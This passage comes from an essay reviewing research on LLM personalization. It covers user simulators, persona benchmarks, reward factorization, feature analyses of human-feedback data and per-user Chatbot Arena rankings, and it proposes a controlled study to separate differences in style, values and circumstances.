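Kirk and colleagues are careful about how far their results extend. They personalized small open models and didn't optimize the prompts, so profiles may work better in the leading commercial systems. Their simulator was GPT-4o, an old model by the time of publication, with a simple description of each participant, so the study shows the limits of a common method, not of simulation in general.

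The test favoured the simulator in one respect, because real people had written about themselves in the profiles. In many synthetic benchmarks, a model writes the profiles. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that biases in model-written personas can make simulated results deviate significantly from real-world outcomes. A better simulator wouldn't correct biases in the profiles it was given.

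Newer models are better at acting on a description. In *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a synthetic profile with hundreds of attributes and then does an everyday task that never mentions the attribute being tested. For instance, a model given a vegan persona might order dinner from a website, and it passes if everything in the basket is plant-based. The best of 20 model configurations passed 84.7% of the tasks. When the same situation appeared as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models passed all four versions only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

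This is progress on one part of the problem, but the benchmark includes only tasks where the trait implies the answer, as veganism does for which dishes are acceptable. A PRISM participant's profile doesn't determine which of four chatbots they will like best, so a model could follow every profile perfectly and still do no better than the single ranking for everyone.

Training a simulator on real behaviour could address this more directly, since the model could learn how people with a given history actually choose. Kirk and colleagues point to HumanLM, which uses reinforcement learning to make a simulator's written account of the user's inner state consistent with what real users did. Another method trains simulators over whole conversations so that they drift less from their persona. Both are more advanced than a prompted GPT-4o, but PRISM-X tested neither, so it provides no evidence that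 they predict individual preferences better.

The data for such a test now exist, because Kirk and colleagues released the simulated results alongside the matching human ones. A trained simulator could rank the same conversations for participants excluded from its training data. To show that its rankings reflected individual differences, it would have to beat the single ranking and do worse when given someone else's profile.

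## Finding the dimensions of disagreement in people's own choices

Researchers can also use people's choices to discover how users differ, instead of deciding it beforehand. Several projects start from real people's data for this reason. But real data isn't enough by itself, because a researcher can still write the list of dimensions first and sort the data into it.

### AlignX: real comments, assembled users

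Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, took this second approach with AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples. About 93% come from Reddit, where a post attracts replies from many people. The researchers treated the variety of replies as evidence of varied preferences, and described each preference as positive, negative or neutral on each of 90 dimensions.

The dimensions come from existing lists. Forty are based mostly on psychology, including the Big Five traits, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Henry Murray's longer catalogue of needs. Seven are qualities such as honesty and harmlessness, taken from earlier preference datasets. The other 43 are content-sharing sites' tags for interests such as pets, anime, camping and weddings.

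The list mixes all three kinds of difference. A wish for concise communication is a matter of style, an interest in parenting probably reflects someone's circumstances, and a need to follow authority is close to a value. For the person whose sister is getting married, the nearest entries are a liking for weddings, skill at saving and a need for close, loyal relationships, but none covers whether siblings owe each other money.

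A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, assigned the labels. From each reply, it rated the writer on each dimension, for example as high in neuroticism, low in neuroticism or impossible to tell. An algorithm then sorted the replies to each post into three clusters of similarly rated replies. A program picked two of the clusters at random, drew one reply from each and marked the first as "preferred".

So no Reddit user preferred that reply to the other one. The procedure doesn't use Reddit's votes, which would at least have recorded some users' opinions.

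The users are built in a similar way. Li and colleagues discarded usernames, so they made each user's history from 16 comments on other posts with ratings like those of the "preferred" reply. Those comments may come from 16 different people. They also had Qwen write a description of each user by giving it both replies and asking who would like the first and dislike the second.

That description reveals much of the answer. The best model trained on AlignX predicted the label 91% of the time when given the description, but no trained model got above 60% when given only the comments or only the past choices.

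The human checks tested whether the labels described the text accurately. On 500 examples, Qwen's labels matched the consensus of four annotators 85% of the time, while agreement among the annotators was 90%. This is good evidence that Qwen can tell a blunt comment from a gentle one, but the checks did not test which kind of comment a given person would prefer.

Results on PRISM, where real people made the choices, are less encouraging. One version of the model predicted 77% of these choices after training on 7% of AlignX, but only 68% after training on all of it. A Mistral model with no such training predicted 67%.

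### MTPA: values that people reported

*MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) builds each persona from real answers to the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the General Social Survey. Unlike in DEEPPERSONA, no model has to guess a persona's values.

Survey designers still chose the dimensions by writing the questions. But each persona's answers come from one real person, so the combinations of answers are real too.

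Tehenan and colleagues gave a model one of these personas and tested its behaviour. Average scores suggested that the models were truthful and safe, but for particular subgroups, the answers were less accurate and aligned inconsistently with values. This method helps to find out whether a model treats some users worse than others, but it can't show how people's values affect which responses they prefer, because the survey respondents never compared two chatbot answers. For example, someone who tells a pollster that family comes first may still want hard-headed advice about loans from a chatbot.

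### PReF: learning the dimensions from a table of choices

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, don't write a list of dimensions at all. Their method, PReF, assumes that a few hidden scoring functions underlie everyone's preferences and tries to recover them from the choices:

> score for user i = wᵢ₁ · f₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · f₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ · fₖ(x, y)

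Here x is the prompt, y is the response, each f is a base function shared by all users, and each w is user i's weight on it. This is the same kind of sum as in PersonalLLM, but PReF learns the functions instead of using existing reward models. Its weights can also be negative, so a user can dislike what others like.

The learning starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Each cell records which response the user chose, though most cells may be empty. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds a few patterns that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. The researchers then train a neural network to calculate the base functions from the text, so they also work for new responses, and refine everything with the Bradley–Terry formula.

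For a new user, only the weights are unknown. PReF estimates them from 10 to 20 of the user's choices, picking each question to reduce the uncertainty in the estimates. In one test, 15 questions picked this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The remaining assumption is that a few functions, added together with fixed weights, can represent everyone's preferences. A base function can depend on the prompt, so PReF can represent people who want detail about health and brevity about travel, but only if enough users share that pattern for it to become one of the functions. The choices of someone with an unusual conviction would probably look like another user's choices with noise added.

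The functions are also hard to interpret because different sets of functions can produce the same scores. Suppose the true functions are warmth and family-mindedness, with Ana's weights at 2 and 0 and Ben's at 0 and 2. If we replace the functions with "warmth plus family-mindedness" and "warmth minus family-mindedness", and change Ana's weights to 1 and 1 and Ben's to 1 and −1, every score stays the same. So the choices can show that Ana and Ben differ without showing that one cares about style and the other about values. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the factorization isn't unique and penalize large weights to stabilize training, but the penalty doesn't make the functions correspond to separate human motives.

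### What the 67% measures

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in science or engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 choices, and in the other 15 the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized revision. Volunteers chose the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

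These are real people's own preferences, which most human checks in this field lack. But the base functions in this study didn't come from people. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play 84 users, each with two traits from a list of seven attributes: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. When they later asked GPT-4 to name the learned functions, its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled the attributes on that prewritten list, so the method had rediscovered what the study started with.

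The 67% also combines the benefit of personalization with any benefit the revisions would have had for everyone. To make a personalized answer, the researchers had GPT-4o revise the default answer in many styles and selected the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. A comparison with revisions selected for a different volunteer would have shown how much of the advantage was personal. Some volunteers nearly always preferred the personalized answer, while others were almost indifferent.

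PReF's other main experiment uses PRISM, but with simulated choices in place of the participants' own. The method needs many users to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't provide, so GPT-4o played the participants and supplied about 110,000 labels. Accuracy improved little beyond six base functions. These functions describe GPT-4o's impressions of people, so they don't show that human preferences have about six dimensions. PRISM-X found that simulated users were much more alike than the people they represented.

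### What a dataset allows people to express

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in finding dimensions instead of choosing them. It distinguishes *measurable* preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict people's choices.

The method first converts both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few active features at a time, then learns 32 recurring differences, about four of which are active per pair on average. GPT-5 reads examples with high values for each feature and describes it, for example as "uses emojis", and another model checks the description against 300 further pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects a response's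 chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

The researchers still chose the number of features, and a language model named them, but nobody decided in advance that emojis or jokes should be on the list. The features also passed a check against the reasons some annotators had written down for preferring a response. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

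On average across five datasets, the features captured about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance. Some preferences, such as liking direct answers, were common to several datasets, but others reversed from one dataset to another. On Reddit, informal language or slang raised a reply's chance of winning by 7 percentage points. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language raised that chance by 9 points, and of the features compared across datasets, informality had the largest negative effect.

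The apparent disagreement about style between these two groups of people may largely be a difference in context. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments that other people wrote, and readers often visit a forum to be entertained. PRISM's participants were talking to a chatbot, often about religion or abortion. The same person could easily upvote a joke on Reddit and dislike one in a chatbot's answer about abortion. AlignX relies on preferences carrying over from forums to chatbots, so this contrast is a problem for it too.

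The way responses are generated also affects which dimensions appear. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in five countries. Participants in both datasets received the same instructions for starting conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model asked to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or recommended practical steps. Two studies of real people can therefore find different dimensions of disagreement simply because participants were choosing between different kinds of responses.

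### What divides the people in Community Alignment

Community Alignment identifies each annotator, so Movva and colleagues could test this more directly. They estimated each feature's average effect and how much that effect varied from person to person.

| Feature of the response | Average effect | Variation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
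| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Effects are given in log-odds and variation as a standard deviation. Most people preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred prose. If effects follow a bell curve, the same calculation suggests that about 10% favoured an emphasis on sustainability.

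So the most divisive feature is a matter of formatting, even in a dataset designed to bring out differences in values. This gives some support to the benchmarks built on style. But people's values may still differ widely. Formatting can matter in almost any answer, while a conviction about religion or family matters only when the question touches on it, so averaging over all prompts makes strong but occasional preferences look weak.

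The value-laden features are also hard to interpret. Annotators strongly disliked responses that stressed sustainability, although 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Someone who rejects such a response may therefore still care deeply about the environment.

Still, some of these differences follow political and national lines. The effects of cultural or spiritual reflection and of sustainability varied with annotators' politics. The effect of responses that promoted traditional, cautious and authority-respecting choices varied by country. The significance tests show that this variation is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. They also can't separate the influence of values from that of circumstances, since countries differ in both.

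Movva and colleagues' features describe responses but not prompts, which limits what they can detect about context. A method that sorts by the request can have the opposite problem. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* trains a reward model with 20 specialized parts, called experts, on a large pool of human and other preference data.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports groupings that come from the data, but they separate requests by topic, not by kind of user. One expert, for instance, mainly handles requests for advice about a personal, professional or academic challenge.

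### 115 personal rankings

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for individual differences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. Of 13,383 users in a public release of the data, 115 had voted at least 25 times. The researchers ranked 20 models for each of these 115 users and compared the personal rankings with the overall one.

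The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts scores after each vote. It was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, under which 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users and suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences.

Noise could explain much of this. Users submitted 59 different queries on average, so with about one vote per query, each model appeared in only about six of a user's votes. Suppose everyone had identical preferences and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A ranking based on 59 votes would then correlate with the true one at roughly 0.6, and a ranking based on 25 votes at roughly 0.4. A wider spread of ratings would raise both figures, so noise doesn't rule out real disagreement, but it makes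 the 0.43 much less surprising.

The 0.04 is even harder to interpret because the same votes gave 0.43 under Elo, a gap that comes from the rating methods. A better check would split each user's votes in half and see whether the rankings from the two halves agree with each other more than with other people's rankings. The paper's main analysis doesn't include this check.

Gârbacea and colleagues then tried to predict the rankings from the topics users asked about and the style of their own messages, such as formal or fragmented. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for everybody. But they tested on only 18 users and had also used those users to select the model, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

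The link with topics would make sense even if all users had the same tastes. People who mostly ask about programming should prefer models that program well, and would presumably rank models differently if they started asking for poems, which is a difference in context. The study didn't look for a dimension of values and didn't find one.

### A test that could separate the three

All these studies use pairs of answers that differ in several ways. Benchmark designers could instead write pairs that differ in only one way, and ask the same people to judge enough of them.

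Take 20 questions about what people owe their relatives, including the one about the wedding loan. Each participant would judge four pairs per question:

1. Both answers give the same advice, but one is warm and the other is frank.
2. One answer recommends helping and the other recommends refusing, in the same style. The question doesn't mention the asker's finances.
3. The same two answers appear, but the question says that the asker has a good salary and no debts.
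4. The same two answers appear, but the question says that the asker has overdue debts.

A week later, participants would judge all the pairs again, for a total of 160 choices per person. The first pair should recommend helping in half of the questions and refusing in the other half, since someone may want warmth only with bad news. The pairs with opposed advice should be warm in half of the questions and frank in the other half.

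The following results are invented. Ana likes warm answers, Ben believes in family duty, and Cleo has a good salary and no debts, but no particular tastes or convictions.

| | Chooses warm | Chooses helping, finances not mentioned | Chooses helping, good salary | Chooses helping, overdue debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Ben | 50% | 88% | 98% | 50% |
| Cleo | 50% | 88% | 88% | 12% |

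Ben and Cleo look identical when the question doesn't mention finances, because Cleo fills in her own. When the question states them, she makes the same choices as Ana, while Ben remains more willing to help.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into gaps in utility. A rate of 98% is a gap of 4 points, 88% is 2, 50% is 0 and 12% is −2. Ben's gaps in the last two columns are 4 and 0, which average 2. Ana's and Cleo's are 2 and −2, which average 0, so Ben values helping relatives 2 points more than they do. Only this difference between people is meaningful, because larger debts in the question would have lowered everyone's average. Subtracting each person's average from their gap in the second column gives the effect of their own situation, which is 2 for Cleo and 0 for the others. The first column gives the style weights directly.

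Each percentage comes from 40 choices. If those choices are independent, the margin of error is about 10 points for 88% and about 15 points for 50%. The difference between Ben's 50% and Ana's 12% would then be clear, but the difference between 98% and 88% could be chance. The question with overdue debts is therefore the most informative, because it puts Ben's conviction in conflict with his interests.

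The repeated pairs help interpret the 50% figures. Ben might choose the warm answer half the time because he doesn't care, or because he firmly wants warmth for some questions and frankness for others. In the first case, his two rounds of choices would agree about 50% of the time. In the second, they would nearly always agree, and averaging over questions would have hidden a real preference.

### Weak points of the design

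The two answers are hard to match in style. Advice to refuse a sister's request may sound colder than advice to agree, even when worded gently, so people who aren't taking the test should rate the warmth of the answers beforehand. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting method would help, because both answers in each pair pass through the same rewriter.

The value estimate is also whatever the stated circumstances don't explain, so it may reflect something other than values. Perhaps Ben's sister once paid his rent, and he thinks of her even when the question describes somebody else. A separate survey on family duty, with questions like those behind MTPA, would provide an outside check. If people with high value estimates didn't report stronger beliefs about family, the estimates would probably reflect something else.

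Finally, someone still has to choose the questions, and a test about relatives won't reveal disagreements about animals or religion. The methods for finding dimensions could help if researchers applied them to controlled pairs on many topics. With pairs that have opposed advice and matched style, PReF couldn't combine warmth and family-mindedness in one dimension, because warmth wouldn't vary, but it could still combine one value with another.

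### Which parts already exist

| Part of the test | Closest existing data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same content in two styles | Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs | Many choices from each person |
| Circumstances stated or withheld | LaMP-QA's questions with hidden explanations | The askers' choices between answers |
| Opposed stances | Community Alignment's four answers with diverse values | Direct opposites and matched formatting |
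| Several people judging the same answers | Community Alignment's 2,582 prompts with at least ten judges | The controlled changes above |
| Repeated choices | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s 75 pairs, judged again after three days | More than ten people |
| A separate measure of values | MTPA's survey answers and PRISM's profiles | Choices on controlled pairs by the same people |

Researchers can't simply join these datasets, because the design needs the same people in every row, but collecting new data would be fairly cheap. At 30 seconds per choice, each participant would need about 80 minutes over the two sessions. At PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, 500 participants would cost about £6,000 in wages.
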